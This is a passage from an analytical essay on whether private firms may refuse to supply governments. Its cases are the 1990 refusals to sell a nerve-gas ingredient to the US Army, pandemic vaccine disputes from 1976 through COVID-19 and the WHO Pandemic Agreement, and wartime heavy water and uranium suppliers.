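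Before the date arrived, the White House had decided to end production of chemical weapons. It announced the decision in May, and on 1 June Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed an agreement to halt production and cut each side's stockpile to 5,000 tonnes by 2002. In July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*, the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, withdrew the request for new production money and prepared to mothball the plants. GAO reported in September that the Pentagon wanted to spend the $47 million on other things. The Army still had no adequate source of thionyl chloride.

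Winzoski argues that the refusals brought this about. In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet foreign minister proposed that both countries stop production at once, and Bush declined. By May the Army could not produce anyway, so Bush had little choice about what he offered as a concession. The timing fits this argument, and an idle production line is easier for a president to give up than a working one.

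Judging by GAO's figures, the programme seems to have been in serious trouble anyway. By the end of August, Marquardt had delivered 64.5% of one canister component for the 1988 programme, 78% of another and only 40.5% of the third, and GAO expected it to need until at least January 1991 to finish. The new chemical plant, originally due in October 1989, would not complete its tests until the end of October 1990. The Army would therefore have missed the 1 October conditions even with all the thionyl chloride it wanted. The administration also gave up the Bigeye bomb, which had technical problems unrelated to the two companies. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that if the Pentagon had not cancelled the programmes, Congress almost certainly would have. According to the Christian Science Monitor's May 1990 editorial *Curtains for Chemical Weapons*, political change in Eastern Europe had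 also weakened the strategic case for the weapons.

The refusals therefore stopped production for the first half of 1990 and probably made the concession easier, but they are unlikely to have ended the programme by themselves.

### What governments had been asking of suppliers

At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, six months before the dispute became public, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers declared their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare." They also backed a treaty to destroy all stockpiles of chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* quotes an Australian delegate who called the declaration the global industry's first joint statement on any subject.

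Some parties gave up little by joining the statement. The parties included Iran and Iraq, both accused of using gas in their war with each other, and European industries linked to Libya's attempt to build chemical weapons. The statement also didn't commit companies to refusing their own governments while the treaty was under negotiation, so Occidental and Mobay went further than it required.

The US government was asking foreign companies to do roughly what Occidental and Mobay were doing. It had criticised West Germany for letting its firms help Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta. According to Newsweek, it had also pressed a German and an Indian company to abandon a sale of 257 tons of thionyl chloride to Iran. In December 1989 it tightened its export rules on chemicals that can be used in weapons.

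It was also relying on companies' judgement. The United States belonged to the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that tried to stop the spread of chemical weapons. GAO reports that for 41 of the 50 chemicals on the group's list, some members imposed no controls and only gave the list to their chemical companies, so that the companies would be careful about whom they sold to. American suppliers also needed reminding to be careful. In 1988 US customs officers seized 118 tons of a mustard-gas ingredient bound for Iran, after 635 tons had already reached Iran and Iraq.

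Officials could answer the charge of hypocrisy. Iraq had used gas, whereas Washington said it wanted the shells only to deter others from using gas until a global ban took effect, and the Soviet Union had the larger stockpile. The difference between the buyers is real, but it is hard for a seller to act on. A company that sells the same chemical in dozens of countries can fairly easily apply a rule against all sales for weapons. If its rule allows sales to trustworthy armies, it must judge which armies those are or accept the word of its home government, which for Bayer was the German government, not the American one.

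Dante Fascell, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Time that the refusals gave the Pentagon a chance to support "the President's own policy of chemical non-proliferation".

### Testing the firms' reasons

To be credible, the firms' reason had to be public, general, and settled before the government applied pressure.

The firms gave their reason openly. Mobay's spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told Time that it was "not ethical" to be involved with things that might end up in chemical weapons. The rule was also general, since it excluded a use rather than a customer. Wilcke worded it too broadly when he said the policy barred the sale of chemicals that "could be used" to prepare chemical weapons. Taken literally, that would have stopped Mobay from selling thionyl chloride to anyone. In practice the rule must have depended on the buyer's intended use, which the Army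 had told Mobay.

The evidence on timing is good but incomplete. Mobay turned down the Army in 1989, before the shortage became acute and before anyone publicly mentioned the Defense Production Act. None of the reports includes the date when either company adopted its policy, and a dated document would have settled the timing.

The firms may also have had self-interested motives. An obvious one is avoiding legal risk, since the makers of Agent Orange had been sued. But neither company cited liability, according to *Pentagon Demanding Chemical* (1990), a Los Angeles Times report in the Roanoke Times. The government could have tested whether liability was the concern by offering an indemnity, but there is no sign that it did.

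Reputation is a more likely motive. Occidental had inherited the scandal of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built over one of its subsidiary's chemical dumps. Bayer was under investigation in Cologne over the sale to Iran of equipment that could help make chemical weapons, which gave its American subsidiary good reason to look scrupulous. The refusal also cost little, because the Army wanted less than a third of what the abandoned Iranian deal would have supplied.

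Winzoski's view of the industry seems to have shifted. In her doctoral thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry* (2007), she concluded that companies involved in defence "can pursue more enlightened ends" than profit. Her later study puts more weight on the industry's wish to repair its image after Agent Orange. Both motives could exist in the same company, and the difference matters less than it first appears when judging a refusal. A government needs to know whether a supplier's rule is predictable and applies to everyone, and a firm that fears for its reputation may keep such a rule very reliably. But it may also drop useful government work because it is unpopular, so a refusal needs a good reason whatever the motive. An objection to helping make nerve gas is clearly a good reason, given that Bush himself had told the United Nations that the world had lived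 too long in the shadow of chemical warfare.

### Whether two refusals made a veto

Congress had appropriated $224.2 million for the M687 over five years. Two unelected companies, one of them foreign-owned, halted production by declining an order worth very little to them. That should trouble anyone persuaded by the democratic argument for the state.

The government could lawfully have overridden the refusals, however. Congress had paid for the shells, and it had passed the Defense Production Act for situations where a supplier would not cooperate. An order under the Act would have settled the matter, probably within weeks. The refusals did make going ahead politically harder, since the administration would have had to compel the sale of a nerve-gas ingredient in public while asking the rest of the world to stop selling it. It could also have looked for a supplier abroad but apparently never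 tried, perhaps for the same reason.

Support for the programme among elected politicians was thin as well. The United States had made no chemical weapons for 18 years before 1987, and in the 1980s the plan survived some Senate votes only because Bush, then vice president, broke the tie. In October 1989 GAO advised Congress to withhold the $47 million because of the delays, but Congress attached conditions to the money instead. An administration confident of its support could have issued the order and defended it.

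The same embarrassment could also stop a programme that deserved to go ahead. If the shells had been essential and the government had held back for fear of bad publicity, most of the blame would have belonged to the government, which had the power to act and the duty to weigh the danger. The companies could fairly decline an ordinary purchase order, but they would have had a much weaker case for defying a rated one. Keeping a stockpile to deter gas attacks was lawful, and reasonable people supported it, so it was not a plainly criminal act, which a supplier must refuse whatever its government says.

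### George, and the supplier nobody can replace

In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar dilemma against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George is in poor health, and the strain of his wife's job is damaging their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the job and the laboratory will exist whether or not he accepts, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

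A utilitarian should tell George to take the job. His family will be better off, the research will go more slowly, and the weapons work will happen either way. Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguish two of Williams's objections to this reasoning. The first is that utilitarianism makes George responsible for what the keener chemist would do, as if George had done it himself. The second is that it requires George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's choices change which act has the best consequences, which Williams considers an attack on George's integrity.

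The utilitarian can reply by counting less obvious consequences. George might be so miserable in the job that he harms himself and his family, or his refusal might encourage other chemists to refuse. Williams doubts that either consideration is enough to justify refusing. If taking the job is right, then George's guilt is irrational on the utilitarian's own view, and it would be odd to let an irrational feeling decide the case. His example has an effect only if other people hear about it and are moved by it. A harder reply is to accept that George should take the job and say that, by refusing, he puts his clean conscience ahead of the people whom the more zealous chemist's weapons might kill.

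The utilitarian argument for taking part assumes that a keener chemist would otherwise do the work. Without a replacement, the argument loses both its main supports, since refusing prevents something and accepting no longer holds back anyone worse. The answer then depends on whether the weapons themselves do more harm than good. A utilitarian who thinks that sarin shells encourage other countries to arm should tell the supplier to refuse, while one who thinks they protect soldiers from gas attacks should regard the refusal as a serious wrong, much worse than George's. A chemical company is poorly placed to settle that question, which is a good reason to let an elected government override the company by lawful order.

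Williams's argument holds up better under the change, because George's opposition to chemical weapons does not depend on who else is available. But it gives the refuser less protection from blame. If George declines and the zealous chemist speeds up the research, George can say that the chemist is responsible, whereas an only supplier that declines is itself responsible for the army's shortage.

Integrity is also harder to claim for a company than for George, who would have had to spend his working life on the research. Employees' work at Occidental and Mobay would probably not have changed, since the plants would have made the same chemical and sent some of it to Arkansas. The firms' better argument was that selling would have made them complicit, because they knew exactly what the Army wanted the chemical for and the Army could not make the sarin without it.

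But there were two suppliers. Each could have reasoned, as George's colleague did, that the other would sell if it refused, and as long as that was possible, neither could block the supply by refusing alone. Once one company had refused and kept to it, the other became the only supplier, and its decision mattered far more than the first company's.

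## Pandemic vaccines: when withholding costs lives

If Occidental and Mobay had sold to the Army, the result would have been more nerve gas. A company that withholds a vaccine during an epidemic leaves people unprotected, and some may die. The property argument for refusal is hardest to defend in such a case, and Nozick wrote about one almost exactly like it.

### The medical researcher and the water hole

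Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, imagines a medical researcher who synthesises a substance that treats a disease and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks this does not limit the researcher's ownership, but he says the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes.

People need both the drug and the water to stay alive, so need cannot explain the difference. Nozick explains it by a condition on ownership that he adapted from John Locke and called the Lockean proviso. Nobody can gain full ownership of an unowned thing if this leaves others worse off than when they were free to use it. The argument then runs:

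1. Before anyone claimed the water hole, travellers could drink from it, so the owner's claim takes something from them.
2. Before the researcher's work the drug did not exist, and the chemicals he used are still easy for anyone else to get.
3. The sick are therefore no worse off than if he had never made the drug.
4. So the proviso limits the owner of the water hole but not the researcher.

The limit applies even to someone who owned one water hole among many and whose hole is the only one left after the others dry up. Nozick adds in a footnote that it does not apply if the hole survived because its owner took special precautions. A vaccine maker that kept its factory ready while competitors closed theirs could claim the same exemption.

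The comparison only partly fits an epidemic. Nozick's researcher uses chemicals that anyone can buy, but in an epidemic the ingredients may run short, and a firm that buys them all does take something from others. A manufacturer may also need a virus sample from the country where the outbreak began. Sharing a sample, unlike sharing water, doesn't use it up, so the country loses little, but it still contributes something that Nozick's researcher didn't need.

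Nozick also thought that an inventor's patent should not stop others who make the same discovery independently. Since people are less likely to look for an invention that is already known, he suggested limiting a patent to roughly the time others would have taken to find it. When dozens of laboratories are working on one virus, that could be months. American regulators authorised the COVID-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Under Nozick's rule, a patent on a pandemic vaccine should therefore be very short. The rule does not cover unwritten know-how, because a company that keeps its methods secret does not stop others from working them out.

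### The duty to rescue

In an example the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, someone walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond to avoid getting muddy. The child is no worse off than if the passer-by had taken another road, yet almost everyone thinks the passer-by has done something terrible. A refusal can therefore be wrong even if it leaves people no worse off.

A defender of Nozick can answer that justice is only one part of morality. According to *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Nozick confined justice to duties that people owe to particular individuals, and it is unclear whether he confined it further to duties that others may enforce. On this reading the researcher may be callous, and people may say so, but the state may not make him sell. The position is consistent, but it gives no reason why a state should never enforce a duty to save lives when the rescue is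 cheap and the state pays for it. France and Germany punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could safely do so, though most American states do not.

The duty to rescue depends on how much the rescuer would have to sacrifice. A firm that can sell a vaccine at a price that covers its costs and leaves a reasonable profit gives up little by selling, so it has a duty to sell. It may not hold back doses to get the highest possible price. A firm that could be bankrupted by lawsuits may fairly ask for an indemnity. The duty also applies to governments. A government that could remove a ruinous risk at little cost shares the blame for the delay if it fails to do so.

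Drug companies reply that if governments forced them to sell at a low price in every emergency, fewer firms would develop vaccines, and the victims of the next epidemic would suffer. This is a good reason to pay the companies well, but it does little to justify withholding a vaccine, since they earn nothing from a vaccine they don't sell.

Public funding further weakens the comparison with the researcher, who seems to have paid for his own work. By August 2020 the US government had committed about $2.5 billion to developing and buying Moderna's vaccine, and government scientists had helped to design it. Pfizer refused development money, but it had an American advance order worth $1.95 billion, and its partner BioNTech had a German grant of up to €375 million. A company with this kind of support cannot easily claim that withholding its vaccine leaves the public no worse off than it would have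 been without the company, because the company might not have had the vaccine without public money.

Public funding gives the public a claim to something in return, but does not establish what. Governments mostly used the money to buy doses. The United States never used its funding to make Moderna teach other manufacturers its process, and lawyers disagreed about whether the contract would have allowed this.

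### Swine flu, 1976: vaccine in vats

In February 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The next month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. The government asked four companies for 200 million doses.

The companies were willing to make the vaccine but wanted protection from lawsuits. In a 1974 case, *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after being vaccinated, because the manufacturer had not given an adequate warning of the risk. Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978, chapter "Liability") that the government offered to take over the duty to warn. The offer did not satisfy the firms. They accepted responsibility for their own negligence, but feared that courts would invent new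 grounds for liability and that they would have to pay to defend baseless suits.

On 24 May one of the four, Merrell, broke off contract talks and demanded an indemnity for everything except negligence. Officials concluded that they could not do without Merrell, which was due to make a quarter of the vaccine. A month later insurers told them that no manufacturer would have cover for the swine flu vaccine after 30 June. The other firms then joined Merrell. They kept producing vaccine in bulk but stopped bottling it.

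The Anti-Deficiency Act, which later defeated the makers of Agent Orange, prevented government lawyers from promising to pay. Congress was suspicious. Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Legislation* quotes Representative Henry Waxman asking whether insurers were using the threat of a pandemic "to blackmail the American people". At the end of July, 100 million doses were sitting in vats.

Congress gave way in August, after a deadly outbreak at an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania was briefly suspected to be swine flu. The cause turned out to be what is now called Legionnaires' disease. Ford signed *Public Law 94-380 (1976)* on 12 August. One of its stated purposes was to secure the manufacturers' participation. Anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from a manufacturer at fault.

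Eleven weeks passed between Merrell's ultimatum and the law. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the dispute ended any hope of vaccinating people in July or August, and vaccination began on 1 October. The firms probably helped cause a delay of one to two months, but the vaccine also needed further trials in children, and the government had ignored earlier warnings. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that in January, before the outbreak, the CDC (the government's disease control centre, which Sencer then ran) had proposed a law to compensate injured people. A member of the surgeon general's staff returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem."

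The epidemic never came, so the delay did no harm, but the vaccine harmed some people. The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, and doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a review of the medical evidence, reports 1,098 cases in the United States between October 1976 and January 1977, of which 532 were in people who had recently had the swine flu vaccine. The extra risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 additional cases.

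According to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling about $3.16 billion by December 1978. The government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600. Courts were still deciding cases years later, including *Gaul v. United States (1984)*.

In hindsight, the companies' demand looks fairly well justified. The insurers had worried less about large awards than about the cost of handling a great many claims, and thousands were filed. The insurers' refusal also seems to have been sincere. They drew up three risk-sharing proposals under pressure from Congress but found no one to cover the largest potential losses. The manufacturers supplied the vaccine once Congress met their demand, and they do not appear to have profiteered. GAO's audit found that they had been paid about $39.7 million against claimed costs of $39.4 million.

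However, Sencer and Millar think that making the demand in public gave people the impression that there was "something wrong with this vaccine", so they blamed it for every illness that followed. Settling liability before an emergency avoids this. Congress has since done so, with a compensation programme for routine vaccines in 1986 and a law in 2005 that shields the makers of emergency products from nearly all lawsuits. But protecting a manufacturer does not compensate the injured. GAO found that the American fund for injuries from emergency products had paid roughly $6.5 million by June 2024, of which only about $400,000 was for COVID-19 products. A government that takes over a firm's risk should also pay the people the product harms.

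### Cipro, 2001: a price cut in days

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news offices and senators, and five people died. The government wanted a large stock of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold as Cipro under a patent that ran until the end of 2003. Bayer never refused to sell the drug, but it would not let other companies make it or offer a price that the government would accept.

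The health secretary's suggestion that the government might buy generic copies led Bayer to lower its price within days. On 24 October it agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77. Canada's health ministry had gone further and ordered a million tablets from a generic manufacturer without Bayer's consent, but it backed down and made its own agreement with Bayer. Neither dispute seems to have delayed supply.

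Bayer was also in a weak position because older antibiotics such as doxycycline worked against anthrax, and because it would not have wanted to argue about royalties while people were afraid to open their post. The bargain is still the clearest success for government use of patents in an emergency, although the government did not have to use the power.

It was also awkward for Washington, which had long pressed poorer countries to respect drug patents. In November 2001, World Trade Organization members meeting in Doha declared that each of them could license others to make a patented medicine and choose the grounds for doing so.

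### COVID-19: doses, indemnities and recipes

American officials used the Defense Production Act heavily for COVID-19 vaccines, but not to compel reluctant vaccine makers. They gave vaccine contracts priority ratings, which required suppliers of filters, bioreactor bags and chemicals to fill the vaccine manufacturers' orders first. Pfizer had no such priority at first, and got help obtaining it as part of its second American order, in December 2020.

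Customers in other countries had to wait. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, who runs the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by doses, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. There was no formal embargo, but American suppliers had to fill rated orders before orders from Indian customers. In June the administration removed the ratings from the contracts of three makers whose vaccines the United States was not yet using. India also stopped most vaccine exports that spring, so it is hard to say how many doses the ratings delayed. A rated order that speeds up supply in one country can slow it in another, and the supplier does not choose which customer has to wait.

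Pfizer chose the terms it sought in Latin America. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in February 2021 that the company had asked governments there to indemnify it even against claims arising from its own negligence, and had asked some to put up state assets, such as embassy buildings and military bases, as security for future legal costs. An official from one country, which the Bureau did not name, blamed the demands for a three-month delay. Pfizer later said it had no intention of interfering with any country's diplomatic or military assets.

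Some indemnity was to be expected. *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability* explains that nearly all developing countries lack laws that compensate people injured by vaccines. A supplier that would have legal protection in the United States therefore has to get it from each government by contract. But Pfizer asked for more than this, and more than Merrell had in 1976, when Merrell offered to answer for its own negligence and did not ask for a lien on federal property.

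In Brazil the delay was longer, and the government shares the blame. Pfizer offered 70 million doses in August 2020, with the first to arrive that December. The health ministry left offers unanswered and then publicly objected to the company's terms. In March 2021 Congress passed a law that let the state accept the liability. The ministry signed for 100 million doses days later, and the first arrived at the end of April. Argentina had provided thousands of volunteers for Pfizer's main clinical trial, but its law on vaccine purchases did not let the government cover a manufacturer's negligence. Argentina changed the rules and signed in July 2021. Both countries were using other vaccines in the meantime, but thousands of people a week were dying during those months.

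Under the duty to rescue, Pfizer was entitled to protection from unpredictable lawsuits but had no good case for protection from liability for its own carelessness. The US government had given it broad immunity by statute. Latin American governments had to negotiate with Pfizer separately and in secret, at a time when it had too few doses to meet demand.

In October 2022 the Financial Times reported that Moderna had turned down China's request for its vaccine recipe in talks in 2020 and 2021, for commercial and safety reasons. To sell in China, a foreign maker had to either transfer its technology to a Chinese company or set up production with a Chinese partner. Moderna was still willing to sell finished doses, though. China never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for its general population and relied on domestic vaccines of an older type, so it makes little sense to measure a delay in supply.

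Moderna offered China the doses that protect people, so it is hard to say that the company withheld a rescue. Its technology can also be used to make other vaccines and drugs, and handing it over would have created a competitor in those markets too. China's insistence on the technology looks mainly like industrial policy, and its government bears most of the responsibility for the result.

The World Health Organization had a better claim on the same know-how. In June 2021 it announced a hub in South Africa where a small company, Afrigen, would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in poorer countries. The WHO asked Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech to help, and they declined. Moderna had already promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen started from the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine and worked out the rest. Afrigen had a laboratory-scale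 version by February 2022 but had not begun trials in people when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023.

The companies said that they could expand production faster in their own network, and that training others would take time from their few experienced engineers. This was a reasonable answer in early 2021, when every spare engineer could add to the supply of doses. It was much weaker by 2022, when doses were plentiful, but by then more vaccine from South Africa would have saved few lives. A South African factory licensed to bottle Johnson & Johnson's vaccine reported in the spring of 2022 that it had no orders. The lasting harm from the refusal is that Africa may enter the next pandemic with less capacity to make its own vaccines.

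### Why taking a patent does not yield a vaccine

Afrigen took eight months to make a laboratory batch, even though it could use Moderna's invention without fear of a lawsuit. Bayer gave way in days because only its patent kept the government from getting a copy. A drug like Cipro is a small molecule that a competent chemist can make by several routes. A generic manufacturer can show with laboratory tests and a small trial that its version matches the original, and a regulator will then accept it based on the original's data.

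A vaccine is much harder to copy. To make an mRNA vaccine, a manufacturer grows a DNA template in bacteria and uses enzymes to transcribe it into RNA. It purifies the RNA, mixes it with fats that form tiny particles around it, then filters, bottles and freezes the result. The patents describe the main inventions but not the mixing speeds that work at factory scale, the suppliers whose fats are pure enough, or the warning signs of a bad batch. Regulators approve a vaccine together with the process that makes it, so a newcomer with a different process has to show again that its product is safe and works.

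Some of this knowledge is in documents such as manuals, test data and batch records. The rest is skill, which engineers teach by working beside their trainees. Trade secret law protects much of the documented knowledge, but the skill may not legally count as a secret.

Help from a vaccine's developer makes a great difference to other manufacturers. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute in June 2020 and helped it with production, and India authorised the institute's version in January 2021. The comparison with Afrigen exaggerates the effect of this help, because AstraZeneca's vaccine was of a different type and the Serum Institute was a far more experienced manufacturer. Help also doesn't guarantee success. In early 2021 a Baltimore contractor that had full instructions from Johnson & Johnson spoiled about 15 million doses by contaminating them with an ingredient of another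 vaccine.

For a government facing a refusal, the kind of thing the firm is withholding therefore decides which powers are worth using:

- If the firm has finished doses or spare capacity, an order to supply can work, because the people who know the process go on running it.
- If the only obstacle is a patent and other manufacturers can already make the product, government use of the patent will work, and threatening it may be enough.
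- If the obstacle is written know-how, an official needs a law that reaches trade secrets, and even with the documents a new manufacturer will need months. Some legal scholars think that the Defense Production Act already reaches them, but no American administration tested that view on a vaccine maker during the pandemic.
- If the obstacle is skill, compulsion mostly fails. A court can order a company to send engineers to a rival's plant, but cannot make them good or patient teachers.

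A state that expects to need a second manufacturer therefore has to arrange for one before the emergency, while it still has something to offer in exchange. It can make training the second manufacturer a condition of a research grant or an advance order, pay for a second factory, or have the firm deposit its process documents with a third party that releases them if the firm stops supplying.

A firm that alone knows how to make a vaccine has more power to refuse than its patents give it. It also has less excuse for refusing, because neither the government nor anyone else can replace it in time to save lives. If the firm will not teach others to make the vaccine, it ought at least to sell as many doses as it can produce, at a price buyers can afford.

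### What the Pandemic Agreement would change

The members of the WHO adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, largely in response to the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines. It binds no company yet, or any government. States cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and it comes into force only after sixty ratifications. In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish the annex. On 13 November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they were still aiming for the World Health Assembly of May 2027. (PABS stands for pathogen access and benefit-sharing.)

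Under the central bargain in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, each "participating manufacturer" would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

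Manufacturers would take on these duties by signing contracts with the WHO, so a company that never signs would owe nothing under the scheme. The European Chips Act similarly depends on the consent of firms that accepted its terms in exchange for a benefit. The annex still has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

The Agreement is much weaker on know-how. It commits states to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". Even in a pandemic, states need only encourage manufacturers to share production information. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that technology transfer was the last point in dispute, between countries that wanted a strictly voluntary approach and countries that wanted stronger obligations. The countries that wanted a voluntary approach largely won. Under this wording, Moderna could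 again decline to help the South African hub.

Other clauses could do more in practice, though they leave much to each government's discretion. States must develop policies on attaching conditions to public research money, and these conditions may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries and access to technology. States must also try to publish the terms of their purchase contracts. This would have helped the Latin American governments, which each had to bargain with Pfizer without knowing what their neighbours had accepted.

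The negotiators are arguing over when a company's obligations should begin. Buder (2026) compares the two main proposals in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The African countries would let the countries that supply pathogens keep control of them, and would bind users to share benefits from the outset. The European Union would work through existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible access. Both proposals include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries warn that full obligations at the research stage would slow science and drive companies to find samples elsewhere. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want and describes them as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries,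 answered that "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, doubts that control over samples gives anyone much power. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) points out that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that it may be impossible to prove which sample the company used. He would attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of the product, where governments have reliable leverage.

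His point about samples is convincing, and it fits what happened with COVID-19, when scientists posted the virus's sequence online and anyone could use it. But it is mostly large, rich markets that have leverage at the point of sale. Argentina and Brazil refused to buy from Pfizer for months, which hurt them more than the company. Love's proposal would work if the United States or the EU made sharing with poorer countries a condition of selling at home. The United States is unlikely to do so, at least under this Agreement. It left the negotiations after President Trump decided to withdraw from the WHO, and BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that it will not be bound. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government would not be pressing them to.

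### Refusing one's own state and refusing a foreign one

In 1976 the companies faced a government that could change the law for them, and it did so in eleven weeks. A company's own state can also order it to supply vaccine, tax its profits, fund its research and compensate the people its product injures. A foreign state can override a patent within its own borders, keep the company out of its market or buy from someone else, but none of these measures will produce a vaccine if the know-how and the factories are abroad.

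The arguments for state authority also mostly apply only at home. A foreign government has no democratic authority over the firm, and the firm owes a foreign public nothing for its success unless that public contributed to it, as Argentina's trial volunteers did. A firm may therefore refuse a foreign government for reasons that would be inadequate at home, such as fear of losing its technology to a state-backed rival.

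The duty to rescue does not depend on nationality. A person dying in Lima has as strong a claim to a dose as one dying in Chicago, and perhaps a stronger claim on this firm, because the US government can compel the firm to supply doses and the Peruvian government cannot. A firm that drives a hard bargain with a rich state risks a rated order or a compulsory patent licence. A poor state can do little to resist the same terms, so the firm's own restraint matters more there.

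A government is sometimes responsible for a firm's refusal to sell. By early 2021, rated orders and advance contracts had committed most of the American vaccine supply to American buyers, so a company that told a foreign health ministry to wait was often passing on its own government's decision. In those cases, the ministry's complaint should be against that government, which used its power to compel sales for its own citizens' benefit and left people elsewhere to rely on the market.

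## Nuclear technology: can a firm keep decisive force from the state?

A vaccine maker that refuses to sell can leave its government without something it badly needs. A company with a nuclear weapon could also threaten the government or bargain with it as an equal. Ben Thompson used this fear to explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had a strong incentive to destroy the company.

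No firm has ever kept decisive nuclear force from the state. No American firm ever had a bomb to withhold, because the government paid for the wartime bomb project and owned its main plants. But private companies and inventors held several things a bomb project needed, including heavy water, uranium ore, patents and industrial skill. Their conduct is the closest available evidence of what happens when decisive force depends on private owners.

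### Heavy water and uranium ore

Heavy water slows the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split, making those neutrons more likely to split other atoms. According to Njølstad and colleagues, scientists in Germany, France and the United States had concluded by the end of 1939 that heavy water was the most promising material for this purpose. When IG Farben approached Norsk Hydro in January 1940, it also asked what it would cost to increase heavy water production tenfold.

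Norsk Hydro's refusal was not an objection to weapons. In March its general manager, Axel Aubert, learned from a French envoy, Jacques Allier, that France wanted the heavy water for its defence. Aubert lent France the entire stock of 185.5 kilograms and agreed to reserve future production for the French if the first experiments succeeded. In return, the company would get 15% of the profits from any technology that came mainly from the loan.

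French investors had provided 90% of Norsk Hydro's founding capital through the bank Paribas, where Allier worked. Bhys writes in *The Perilous Mission of a Paris Banker during the ‘Phoney War’*, a history on the bank's website, that Norsk Hydro declined the German order "on various pretexts". Its question about how IG Farben would use the heavy water may have been one of these pretexts. Norsk Hydro seems to have chosen a side in the war, and Aubert did so at some risk. He told Allier that the Germans would shoot him if France lost.

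They didn't, but after occupying Norway they made him increase the plant's output and deliver all of it. Ole Kristian Grimnes, a historian who contributed to Njølstad's volume, cites an estimate that Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from the plant, half of what it might have had without the Allied attacks. Grimnes thinks the loss had no effect on Germany's efforts to build a bomb, because officials had given up on building one by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack. Norsk Hydro's refusal kept heavy water from Germany for a few months but probably did not change the outcome of the war.

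Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, had uranium to sell but could not interest the US government in it. The company mined extremely rich ore in the Congo. In 1939 it lent eight tons of uranium oxide to a French team led by the physicist Frédéric Joliot and negotiated for a share in the team's reactor patents. In May 1940 Sengier ordered half of the company's African uranium stock shipped to Staten Island in New York, according to the Nuclear Museum.

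The ore stayed there for more than two years. The National Park Service recounts that soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, an American diplomat asked Sengier for cobalt and ignored his suggestion that the government should want his uranium instead. In the autumn of 1942 Sengier applied for a licence to send some of the ore to Canada, and Kenneth Nichols heard about it. Nichols was second in command of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and he quickly bought the ore on Staten Island and the stock still in Africa. The contracts covered 4,200 tons.

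Sengier had bargaining power. Of the other two known sources of uranium, the one in Czechoslovakia was in German hands and the one in Arctic Canada had much poorer ore. But the terms of sale look like ordinary commerce. A U.S. Department of Energy record of the purchases lists refined uranium compounds at $1.55 a pound in March 1943, and an option for the government to extract the radium from one lot and sell it back to Union Minière's sales company. There is no sign that Sengier asked for any limit on how the uranium was used. In 1946 the United States gave him its Medal for Merit.

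### Szilard's patents

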